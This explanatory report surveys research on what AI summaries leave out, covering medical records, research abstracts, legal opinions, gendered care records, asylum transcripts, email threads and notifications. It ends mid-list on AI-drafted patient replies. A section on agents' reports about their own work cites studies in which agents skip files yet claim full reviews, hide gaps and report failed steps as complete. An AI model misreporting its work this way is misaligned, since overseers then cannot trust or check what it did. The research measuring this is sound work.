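The reviewers in the emergency and discharge studies knew they were looking for errors, had the notes in front of them and worked in pairs. The discharge study excluded stays of more than six days, partly because reviewers would have had too much to read. A doctor taking over a patient who has been in hospital for a month has even more to read and less time to read it. Kahl and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 million patient encounters in which clinicians spent a little over five minutes reviewing each chart.

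How thoroughly reviewers search also affects how many omissions they find. When Lin and colleagues used software to point clinicians to possible omissions, the clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary. Those summaries came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model used in the pilot, where physicians reported omissions in only a quarter of drafts. The pilot's extra drafting steps may account for some of the difference, but its unaided physicians probably missed many omissions.

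Even experts with enough time don't agree completely. For *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), seven physicians voted on key facts that clinicians had chosen in advance. A single physician's agreement with the majority had a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reviewers in the emergency and discharge studies also had to decide which facts mattered, which gave them more to disagree about.

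## Tests on research papers, books and case files

Experts who compare summaries with patient records often disagree about which missing facts matter. Controlled tests partly avoid this problem by comparing summaries with each other. Researchers give several models the same document, or give one model two versions that differ in a single detail. Comparing the summaries can show whether omissions are random or systematic, which an omission rate can't.

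Suppose a council uses a model to summarise the care records of 500 men and 500 women, and 100 of the summaries leave out a health problem. If the omissions are random, they will affect about 50 men and 50 women. If the model tends to drop women's health problems, nearly all 100 summaries could be of women's records. The omission rate is 10% either way, but in the second case the council would give women less care than men with the same needs. A caseworker who reads one summary at a time would probably never notice the pattern.

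### Qualifiers lost from research summaries

Research findings usually come with qualifiers, such as whom the researchers studied and for how long. Dropping a qualifier is a partial omission that makes the finding sound more general than it is. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) looked for this in 4,900 summaries from ten models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3.3, Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. The sources were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles, though not every model summarised all of them.

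Two experts classified the conclusions of each text as *restricted* or *generalised*. They counted a text as generalised if it did at least one of the following:

- made a claim about a whole category without giving a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- reported a result in the present tense, where the past tense would limit it to the people studied
- recommended an action

A summary counted as overgeneralised if it contained a generalised conclusion and the original did not. A third researcher classified 100 of the texts without knowing which came from a model, and mostly agreed with the experts (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

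Across all the abstracts, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the originals, but the models differed widely. The table shows the results for seven of them when the instruction asked only for a summary, with percentages calculated from Peters and Chin-Yee's counts.

| Model | Restricted originals that became generalised | Generalised originals that became restricted |
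|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 10 of 92 (11%) | 13 of 108 (12%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 (18%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 (28%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 (36%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 41 of 92 (45%) | 8 of 108 (7%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 71 of 80 (89%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

GPT-4 Turbo broadened restricted conclusions six times as often as it narrowed generalised ones, and LLaMA 3.3 broadened nearly all the restricted conclusions. Claude 2 broadened and narrowed conclusions at similar rates. GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 3.3 dropped qualifiers systematically, so their errors would not cancel out, and a doctor who read 50 of their summaries would get an overconfident picture of the research.

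Peters and Chin-Yee also compared 600 summaries of the full articles, by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, with summaries that experts had written for the digest *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so the models overgeneralised less than five times as often as the experts. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a generalised conclusion, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply about 68% for the models. The experts were writing for other doctors, and press officers might have exaggerated more than they did.

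One trial in the test was of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. Its abstract concluded that two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in such patients. A doctor who wants a drug that will also help a teenage patient lose weight could rule out dulaglutide from the original conclusion, but not from the summary. The summary also omits that the trial compared the drug only with a placebo, which matters if the patient already takes a drug that works.

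Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalised conclusion to 1.90 times those with the plain instruction (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's generalised summaries rose from 46 to 87 out of 100, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may itself encourage it, but they did not test this. Telling the models to work step by step made no significant difference. Lowering the *temperature* from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and many chatbots don't let users change it.

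These figures measure how broad the claims were, and many of the changes were harmless. One summary counted as broader because it used the present tense, reporting that coffee "does not" significantly increase extra heartbeats, while the abstract used the past tense. Few doctors would act differently because of that. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether other evidence justified the broader claims. They found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more, but their tests ended in March 2025, so this trend may not have continued.

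### Summaries of many papers at once

In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) asked ten specialists to answer one clinical question each in 200–300 words. Three models (Anthropic's Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) then answered the same questions. Software searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and the models selected the relevant abstracts and summarised them.

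Each specialist scored all four answers to five questions, leaving out the question they had answered themselves. They didn't know which answers came from a model. For completeness, they started from 10 and took off a point for every missing concept, missing key reference or incomplete statement, so the average scores can be read as numbers of gaps:

| Author | Completeness score | Average gaps per answer | Difference from specialists |
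|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 8.86 | 1.1 | – |
| Sonnet | 8.40 | 1.6 | not significant |
| GPT-4o | 8.26 | 1.7 | significant |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.86 | 2.1 | significant |

The gap between the specialists and Sonnet may be real, because a test with ten questions could easily miss a difference of this size. The reviewers preferred the specialist's answer in 26 of 50 comparisons. They correctly identified it in 32, compared with about 12 or 13 expected from guessing.

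The reviewers had no list of what each answer should contain, so they judged omissions by their own knowledge of the field. Some omissions happened before the models wrote anything, because the software retrieved only abstracts and the reviewers valued details from the body of the papers. The reviewers also valued drug doses, which the models were instructed to include. One reviewer correctly identified the specialist's answer but thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dosing ranges. The models wrote their answers in early 2025, and Lozano and colleagues note that newer models may do better.

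### Long documents and the position of a fact

Whether a fact from a long document reaches the summary can depend on where it appears, an effect known as *position bias*. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models answered questions more accurately when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of the input than when it was in the middle.

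*Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) located the passages that summaries drew on, to check whether the middle of a source contained less of importance. The reference summaries drew evenly on the whole source in every dataset but one, where they favoured the end. All the models neglected the middle before extra training. Training them on documents with shuffled sections could reduce this bias, but it also made their citations and evidence worse.

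Position bias can favour one group of people over another. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment* cites an experiment in which researchers sorted tweets by dialect before a model summarised them, and the summaries could favour whichever group came first. Whether a hospital lists notes newest first or oldest first might likewise affect which facts a summary omits, although the experiment did not use patient records.

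*ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) measured how much of the important content survives in summaries of 1,049 legal opinions. The opinions averaged about 4,400 words, and annotators had marked the sentences that stated a legal issue, a reason or a conclusion. One conclusion assigned 10% of the fault for a car accident to the defendant and 90% to the plaintiff. Elaraby and Litman broke each important argument into separate facts and had another model check whether the summary included them. A summary's score is the share of each argument's facts that it covered correctly, averaged across the arguments.

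The best of eight models covered about 73% of this content and the worst 54%. The human-written reference summaries covered 98%, which Elaraby and Litman treat as an upper limit. They ran the same test on 40 articles about computer graphics, where the best model scored about as well as the human summaries or slightly worse, depending on which model marked them. About three-quarters of the text in the articles contained arguments, compared with 8% in the legal opinions. The models therefore seem to have struggled most to find a few important sentences in a long text, which summarizing a hospital chart also requires.

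The omissions in the legal summaries were partly systematic. The models were more likely to include some types of argument than others, and coverage also depended on where an argument appeared. But all eight models were small enough for the researchers to run on their own computers, so commercial products may do better. The automatic scores also only moderately matched those of legal experts (a correlation of about 0.6).

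Books are a harder test. *FABLES* (2024) examined both false statements and omissions in summaries of whole books. Closely related earlier work had assessed coherence, which a reviewer can judge without reading the book. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) arranged key facts in a tree and measured how many of them summaries included from each level of the tree and each part of the input. Measuring both separates two possible causes of omission, since a summary could leave out a minor detail from the middle of a book because it is minor or because of its position.

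A newer comparison, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), suggests that models and people still summarise differently. It tested versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi against human writers. Human reviewers scored all five models significantly differently from the human writers on informativeness and faithfulness, but only one model differed significantly on conciseness. Statistical significance doesn't indicate how large a difference is, and informativeness covers more than omissions.

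Position bias also varies. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews research in which some models favour the beginning of a text and others the end, and the effect changes with the length of the input and the task. The bias nearly disappears in some practical systems that first retrieve relevant passages. An organisation could find out where its own tool loses information by moving the same fact to different places in a document and checking when the summary omits it.

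### Care records that differ only in gender

The same approach can show whether a model treats groups of people differently. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 descriptions of older people's care needs from a London council's records. He had a model rewrite each one, changing only the gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". He excluded texts that would not make sense after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentence or word counts no longer matched.

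Four models then summarised both versions: Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, and the older BART and T5. Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences. BART and T5 showed some, with no clear pattern. Gemma used more words about physical health in the men's summaries than in the women's (15,065 compared with 14,391), and also more about mental health (3,623 compared with 3,351). It described men as "disabled" 18 times and women once.

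The overall differences in health words are modest, at about 5% and 8%, but some pairs of summaries differ a great deal:

| Gemma's summary of the man | Gemma's summary of the woman |
|---|---|
| Had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 after a fall | Had "subsequent health complications" after a fall |
| Had a serious fall and broke a bone in his neck | Has a "current situation" and "healthcare needs" |
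| Has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility | Is independent "despite her limitations" |

Rickman tested whether the differences arose because Gemma had invented illnesses for men. He searched the summaries for 54 medical terms that were absent from the original records. Across all four models, he found only 18 invented terms out of almost 1.6 million opportunities, and more of them concerned women than men. The differences therefore arose mostly because Gemma had omitted or softened women's health problems.

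An ordinary audit might miss this, because "health complications" is accurate and a reviewer who saw only the woman's summary might accept it as a sensible way to save space. The bias is visible only when her summary is compared with the man's, in which the same model kept the details. Councils allocate care according to need, so a woman whose summary describes her as independent may wait longer for help than a man with an identical record.

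Rickman didn't measure whether this happens, because nobody used the summaries to make decisions. He also limited the records to 500 words and tested a small version of Gemma that Google has since replaced. Two models of similar size and age differed completely in whether they downplayed women's needs, so the results don't show that language models do this in general, and a council can't rely on a test of one model when it buys another.

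The type of case may matter as well. In *Evaluating LLM summarisation in high-risk, public-sector contexts*, Rickman reports interim results on how many risk-relevant facts six other models kept when summarising criminal cases. They kept 93% of the facts in shoplifting cases and 84% in terrorism cases, so the share they omitted was more than twice as high in the cases where an omission could do the most damage. The gap ranged from about 2 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 21 for GPT-4o mini. With a different method of matching facts to the summaries, the share kept in terrorism cases fell to 74%. Most of these models, too, were small and cheap.

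### Government trials

Officials have also tested summaries on real case files, but with less control over the conditions. In January and February 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, hired Amazon to try out language models. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* recounts that Amazon chose Meta's Llama 2 to summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry and told it to pick out recommendations, mentions of ASIC and calls for more regulation. Ten staff members did the same task. Reviewers who didn't know which summaries came from the model gave the staff 81% of the available points and the model 47%, according to interest.co.nz.

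The scores combine several qualities, so they are not omission rates. But the official report, as quoted by Riotact (2024), lists the model's limited grasp of nuance and context among its most significant problems. The assessors also thought the summaries could create extra work, because staff would have to check the facts or the original explained things better. IDM's *ASIC calls a halt to GenAI test* reports that ASIC discontinued the experiment. Llama 2 is now long out of date, and Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* quotes ASIC as expecting later models to do better.

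A larger trial took place in Britain, where officials decide asylum claims partly from interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a tool that summarises these transcripts. The ministry tested it in two eight-week phases in 2024. Sixty officials used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, and 15 worked without it in each phase. In total, the officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

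Officials with the tool took an average of 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts. Only 26 of them answered the survey after the first phase. Of those, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. The summaries didn't indicate where in the transcript each statement came from, which made omissions and errors harder to check. Some officials said this also limited the time they saved.

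Technical specialists read every summary before the officials received it. They removed 9% because the summaries were inaccurate or lacked information, but the evaluation doesn't report how many had each fault. The ministry later reviewed a sample of decisions, found similar quality in both groups and concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed the decisions. However, the officials saw only summaries that had passed the specialists' check, so the trial can't show how the other 9% would have affected their decisions.

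The Home Office says officials cannot decide a claim from the summary alone, and none of the 11 people it interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. Their answers are only weak reassurance, since the pilots in the automation studies misjudged how much they relied on their aids. Officials saved time on reviewing transcripts, so they may have read them less closely.

It is unclear how widely officials now use the tool. In January, Alsherif (2026) wrote in *Saving time, risking lives*, for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, that the Home Office would roll it out that month. In *Asylum*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question in March, Norris (2026) still described it as something the department had piloted. Lawyers have said the tool could be challenged in court. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, the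 tool writes new text for the official to consider, and so filters the applicant's evidence instead of just organising it.

The trial was also too small to detect most systematic omissions. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it had too few cases to test other characteristics fully. Researchers could use Rickman's method without any asylum decisions, by changing only the applicant's gender in a set of transcripts, summarising both versions and comparing what the tool left out. Nationality would be harder to change, because an account of persecution in one country may make no sense in another.

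## Summaries of meetings, emails and notifications

A model that summarises a legal opinion or an asylum interview works from a finished document, but a stream of work messages may have no natural end. Several people write in it, often about more than one subject, and any of them can correct an earlier message hours or days later. A summary that was complete when the model wrote it can therefore be out of date later the same day.

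A doctor who reads a chart summary has already decided to deal with that patient, but a manager with 60 unread threads uses their summaries to decide which to open. If she leaves a thread closed because its summary looked routine, she misses everything the summary left out. The summary has then worked like an alarm filter that suppresses a signal, except that nobody chose the threshold.

### A decision reversed in the ninth message

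Take an invented thread of twelve emails about a repair in a block of council flats:

- **Messages 1–3:** Priya, who manages repairs, suggests turning off the water on Tuesday. Two colleagues agree.
- **Message 4:** Priya confirms Tuesday, 9 a.m. to 3 p.m.
- **Messages 5–8:** They settle who will put up notices, where the plumber can park and who has the key to the pump room.
- **Message 9:** Priya writes that a tenant has dialysis at home on Tuesdays, which needs running water, so the work will move to Thursday.
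- **Messages 10–12:** The others reply "fine by me", "thanks" and "see you then".

The caretaker comes back from leave on Monday and reads this:

> The team agreed to turn off the water on Tuesday from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. for a pipe repair. Sam will put up notices. The plumber will park behind the building and collect the pump-room key from the office.

A caretaker might read in a summary of an email thread that he needs to turn off the water on Tuesday, but not that a tenant will be on dialysis at the time. The summary seems to contain everything he needs, so he has no reason to open the thread, and he turns off the water during the tenant's treatment.

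Every sentence in the summary matches something in the emails, and the team did agree on Tuesday, so a reviewer who checked only for unsupported statements would find nothing wrong. If the summary had said "the water will be off on Tuesday", the reviewer could have called it false. Counting facts would not raise much alarm either, because the summary conveys five of the seven main points (the original date, the repair, the notices, the parking and the key) and omits only the new date and the dialysis.

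The same summary could result if the model read all twelve messages but left out the ninth, or if the software produced it after the eighth message and never updated it. A label such as "covers messages 1–8 of 12" would warn the caretaker that a summary was out of date, but not that an up-to-date one had left out the reversal.

### Omissions in meeting and thread summaries

Meetings have the same problem, since people change their minds as they talk. Kirstein and colleagues have listed the errors that models make when summarising them. *What's under the hood* (2024) distinguishes *total omission*, where a relevant point is missing entirely, from *insufficient detail*, where the summary mentions an important topic but leaves out the details discussed. The caretaker's summary would probably count as insufficient detail, because it mentions the date of the repair but not the change. It did more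 harm than leaving out the repair altogether would have, because he would then not have touched the water.

Their list also has a separate category for statements credited to the wrong participant or given without the participant's name. If a summary reports an objection but leaves out that the safety officer raised it, the error may therefore not count as an omission. In *What's Wrong?* (2024), they refined the scheme into nine types with less overlap and tested how well GPT-4 could identify them. They added a category for irrelevant content, because earlier lists covered missing and incorrect information but not the unrelated material that models tended to include.

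Even trained annotators found the definition of omission in *Is my Meeting Summary Good?* (2024) hard to apply. They received a handbook and a week of preparation, then marked whether each type of error was present. After the first 15 samples, the researchers met each annotator and revised the guidelines, mainly because of the new definition of omission.

These studies are more useful for defining omissions than for estimating how often current products make them. The more recent *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests a way of detecting omissions in meeting summaries. Its test used 80 matched pairs, each with one covered fact and one omitted fact. Because the researchers set the share of omissions in advance, the results don't show how often summaries omit facts. After an adjustment for harmless rewording, the method separated omitted from covered facts only a little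 better than chance.

In *Summaries, Highlights, and Action items* (2023), Asthana and colleagues tested automatic recaps on meetings that participants had recorded at work. One format listed key moments, and the other gave minutes divided into chapters that followed the order of the conversation. If people returned to a subject later, the software put that discussion in a new chapter. A reader who opened only the chapter with the original decision would miss a reversal recorded in a later one. The transcript could also give everyone in a conference room the same name, which made it unclear who agreed to what.

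The study had few participants, all with technical backgrounds. Some were uncomfortable recording their colleagues, so they may have left their more sensitive meetings out of the study. The system also split the work among several models instead of giving one model the whole transcript, so its errors may not occur in current products.

Evidence on email and chat is even thinner. *ThreadSumm* (2026) tested summaries of nested online discussions, in which replies branch off from one another. Two students rated each summary's coverage of the content from 1 to 5. Like the thoroughness scores for scribes, these ratings don't identify what was missing. Ratings of forum discussions also can't show how often a summary of office email misses a reversed decision, so the size of the risk in the caretaker example is unknown.

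### Apple's notification summaries

Apple's notification summaries condense several phone alerts into one short message. In December 2024, the BBC complained that the feature had displayed false headlines alongside the BBC's logo, according to Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors*. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) describes two of the best-known errors. One summary of a BBC headline stated that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. Another reduced a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, to "Netanyahu arrested".

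The Mangione summary reported an event that had not happened, which is an error of commission. The Netanyahu summary became false through a partial omission, because leaving out the word "warrant" turned an order for his arrest into an arrest. Neither summary was a true statement that lacked context. Such summaries may well have been more common, but complaints about alerts, like incident reports about scribes, probably undercount them.

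In January 2025, Apple suspended notification summaries for news and entertainment apps in the iOS 18.3 update. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that Apple planned to bring them back in a later update. Summaries for other apps continued, shown in italics, and Apple added a warning to the settings that they could contain errors. Silicon Republic explains that users could also turn off summaries for a single app from the lock screen.

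Italics show that a model wrote the text, but not that something is missing. The suspension covered the summaries that outsiders could check most easily. Thousands of people can compare a summarized news alert with the published headline, but only the sender and recipient of a private message can tell that its summary left out "not".

These cases are individual alerts, so they don't show how often errors occur. Willison understood that a small model running on the phone wrote the summaries, so they are weak evidence about the larger models that summarise email and meetings.

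### Reports that AI agents write about their own work

An *AI agent* is a language model that can take actions through software, such as editing files and running commands. It may work for an hour on a programming task, then write a short report for the person who assigned it. The report summarizes a long series of actions that this person usually has not watched. The evidence is better for these reports than for email summaries because the software automatically logs each action, so researchers can compare the report with the log.

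Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' reports with their actions in 5,115 real programming sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. The other 90.6% is not an omission rate in the sense used for medical notes, because most of those actions probably didn't matter. Readers don't need a list of every file the agent opened.

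When agents followed their stated plan, their reports tended to match the log. More worryingly, the further they departed from the plan, the more the sequence of actions in their reports resembled the plan they had abandoned. A caretaker would be misled in a similar way if told that work was happening on Tuesday after the team had moved it to Thursday. The study's comparison is coarse because it uses only six broad types of action and most reports contain few claims.

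*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) directly measured the work that agents skipped. The researchers hid one to four defects in each set of files, such as the code of a payments service, then asked agents running on 12 models to review the set and state the scope of their review. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw at least one line that appeared in no other file.

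| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Hidden defects it failed to report |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32%) | 32% |
| Skipped files and said so | 152 (13%) | 77% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 213 (19%) | 42% |
| Skipped files but claimed a full review | 409 (36%) | 58% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 68% of runs. In four-fifths of those runs, the report either left this out or concealed it with a false claim. The agents that admitted to skipping files missed the most defects, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

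Models differed in how they misled readers. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a full review in only 10% of its incomplete reviews, but it left the gap unmentioned in 66%. Claude Opus 5 made the false claim in 59% of its incomplete reviews and mentioned the gap in all the others. Grok-4.6 would therefore rank well ahead on a test that counted only false claims, but Claude Opus 5 would rank ahead if the test also counted unmentioned gaps.

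In another experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues told agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents. The agents then opened more files, but when a review was still incomplete, the final report hid the gap in 83–100% of runs, depending on the model. All these rates come from five scenarios that the researchers designed to be demanding, because smaller sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates are not estimates of how often it occurs in everyday tasks.

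*Multi-step SWE* (2026) had agents build on their own code over a series of steps and checked each step with tests. Agents reported the step as complete, without naming a failing check or missing requirement, in 52% of the steps that failed and 73% of those that passed. Since 65% of all steps failed, these figures imply that about 57% of the steps with such a report had still failed.

Some of these agents may not have detected the failure, because they usually stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. But in many cases the session contained evidence of the defect, and the agent explained it away or stopped anyway. The two Claude models reported gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, and no other model exceeded 37%.

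Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection of real sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. This figure counts claims rather than omissions, but many of the claims also conceal unfinished work. In one case the agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done." In another, it wrote that all changes were in place although some of the controls on the page still worked the old way.

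Yang and colleagues drew the 435 reports at random, so their figure includes errors that the user never noticed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) covers only failures that users reported, and in 10.3% of these the agent misstated its own actions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives much lower rates. On a set of tasks shared with earlier models, an automated classifier flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's training episodes as having a final report that contradicted the model's actions, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. The classifier flags only clear-cut contradictions, so it could miss an agent that skipped half the files and didn't say so.

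Another Anthropic test, "code summary honesty", comes closer to measuring omission. The model has to summarise a record of programming work that includes failures a user would probably overlook, such as failed tests. According to the company blog Digital Applied (2026), 4.6% of Claude Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also says Claude Opus 4.8 is much less likely than its predecessors to leave flawed code unreported.

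Rates of misreporting by Claude Fable 5 vary widely across the three measurements. Its reports contradicted its actions in about 0.20% of training episodes, it summarised planted failures dishonestly 4.6% of the time, and it falsely claimed a full review in 39% of Smyth and colleagues' runs. The training figure covers many episodes in which there may have been nothing to hide, while Smyth and colleagues chose tasks long enough that an agent might skip some of the work. The long, tedious reviews a manager assigns are likely to be closer to those tasks.

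## Experiments on whether readers notice what is missing

A manager who reads an agent's report can ask about the files it skipped only if she suspects it skipped any. Psychologists were studying whether people notice such gaps decades before language models wrote summaries, mostly by giving volunteers incomplete accounts of everyday problems. Medical researchers have since planted faults in reports and draft messages and counted how many of the faults clinicians correct.

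### A fault tree with missing branches

A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. Engineers use these trees to estimate risk, so a forgotten branch can make a system look safer than it is. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice missing branches in a tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble, vandalism and "all other problems".

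Participants saw a diagram that branched into the reasons a car might fail to start, and they estimated the share of failures each branch accounts for. Some saw the full tree, and others saw a version without three of its branches. Cars still fail to start for the omitted reasons, so participants who saw the shorter tree should have counted those failures under "all other problems".

| Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
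|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | – |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine trouble | 22.7% | 61.1% |

The last column adds the 7.8% to the share that people with the full tree gave to the removed branches. Many drivers would suspect a flat battery first, yet people whose tree didn't mention batteries put less than a quarter of failures under "all other problems". The answer in the second row is close to the 12.8% that results from deleting the three branches and scaling up the rest to fill 100%. These participants treated the list in front of them as nearly complete, and experienced mechanics did little better.

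*Fault Trees* also found that people judged a branch more important when they saw it split into two. A summary of a patient's chart that splits a minor complaint into two bullet points might likewise make the complaint seem more important, and would leave less room for a serious problem such as an ulcer.

Later researchers disagreed about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

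- **Availability:** people judge by what comes to mind, and a cause that isn't on the list is less likely to.
- **Ambiguity:** the branches have vague boundaries, so someone who files an ignition fault under "battery" hasn't overlooked it.
- **Credibility:** people assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important.

To separate them, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible their story about the tree was and separately observed which causes people could think of.

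If readers overlook omissions because the missing facts don't come to mind (availability), they need something that reminds them of those facts. If they overlook omissions because they trust the list to be complete (credibility), they need to know how much its author tends to leave out. That trust can be reasonable. A doctor whose colleague always records ulcers can treat a note that doesn't mention one as evidence that the patient has none, but she would be wrong to trust software in the same way if it hasn't been shown to be as consistent. Human notes aren't always reliable either. *For the record* cites work in which nurses failed to record 50.5% of the patient problems they had discussed aloud.

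Unlike the fault tree, which had a box for everything it didn't list, a consultation note has no line for "all other problems", so its reader gets even less encouragement to think about them.

### One-sided evidence and half an article

People who saw the shortened tree could not have known it was shortened. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence*, studied people who knew when information was missing. Participants read the background to several legal disputes, and some also read one or both sides' arguments. They all then predicted how many jurors would favour the plaintiff.

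Participants who heard only one lawyer's argument leaned towards that side, even though they knew the other lawyer would argue the opposite. They were also more confident than participants who heard both sides, although generally less accurate. Prompting them to consider how strong the other side's case was reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

This is discouraging for general warnings. A label saying that a summary may be incomplete tells readers roughly what these participants already knew.

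Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, ran a larger experiment without telling participants that anything was missing. The 1,261 Americans read about a school whose water supply was drying up, and recommended whether it should merge with another school or stay separate. A control group of 252 read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The others read the neutral point and only one side's three arguments.

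In the control group, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of people who had read the case for merging and about 23% of those who had read the case against. Most people in every group thought a majority of others would agree with them.

Gehlbach and colleagues asked the control group and half of the others how adequate their information was. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings of people who had read all seven points and people who had read four differed by 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.021 to 0.022). The two groups also felt equally competent to decide, but people who had read only one side were slightly more confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100, compared with 65).

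The adequacy scale is an imperfect measure of whether people sensed a gap, because it also covered how believable, relevant and trustworthy the information was, and half an article can be as believable as a whole one. But participants also answered a direct question about whether they understood enough of the key details, and every group's average was around two-thirds of the way up the scale. They said they had some questions left, but these apparently didn't make them feel that they knew too little to decide.

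The remaining participants who had read one-sided articles then read a second article with the missing arguments. Gehlbach and colleagues expected them to keep their first opinion, as people often do on subjects such as capital punishment. Most did, but enough changed their minds that the group's recommendations ended up close to the control group's. Changing their minds was probably easier because few people hold strong views about a fictional school.

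The damage was therefore largely reversible once people saw the rest. Participants who hadn't seen a second article rated how curious they would be to read one at about 70 out of 100 on average. A nurse might be just as curious about the full chart but not have time to open it.

One could object that the experiment's result is obvious, because nobody could have known about arguments they had never seen. Gehlbach and colleagues accept this as a limitation, but reply that people outside the laboratory are often in the same position. This is certainly true of a later reader of the knee note, though not of the clinician who signs it.

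### What makes a gap visible

Consumer researchers call insensitivity to missing information *omission neglect*. In a typical experiment, people rate a product from a description that covers only some of its important features. Those who know little about such products tend to hold their opinions as firmly as if they had read a full description, even though the gaps should make them more cautious.

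Work by David Sanbonmatsu, Frank Kardes and their colleagues suggests that people are more likely to notice that a product description lacks something if they know the product category well, see the description beside a fuller one of a rival product, or think about what matters to them before they read. For readers of summaries, these conditions correspond to expertise, a comparison case and a checklist.

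Expertise, comparison and checklists all have limits. The mechanics knew that cars have batteries, so expertise seems to help only if people use it to search for what isn't there. Comparison works well in research, as with Rickman's paired care records, but a caseworker seldom has a second summary to compare. A checklist is the most practical because a reader can use it with a single document. It replaces "is anything missing?" with narrower questions such as "does this note record whether she has ever had an ulcer?"

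Gehlbach and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, a looser version in which people list their open questions before they judge. Brenner's experiment gives some reason for caution, because prompting people to think about what they hadn't heard only partly corrected their predictions.

### Physicians checking drafted replies

The volunteers in these experiments had little at stake, and most had no training in the subject. Biro's group, which also ran the two-product scribe audit, tested professionals in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each reviewed 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending".

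Four of the replies had serious faults, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

- a mistake in the name of a medicine
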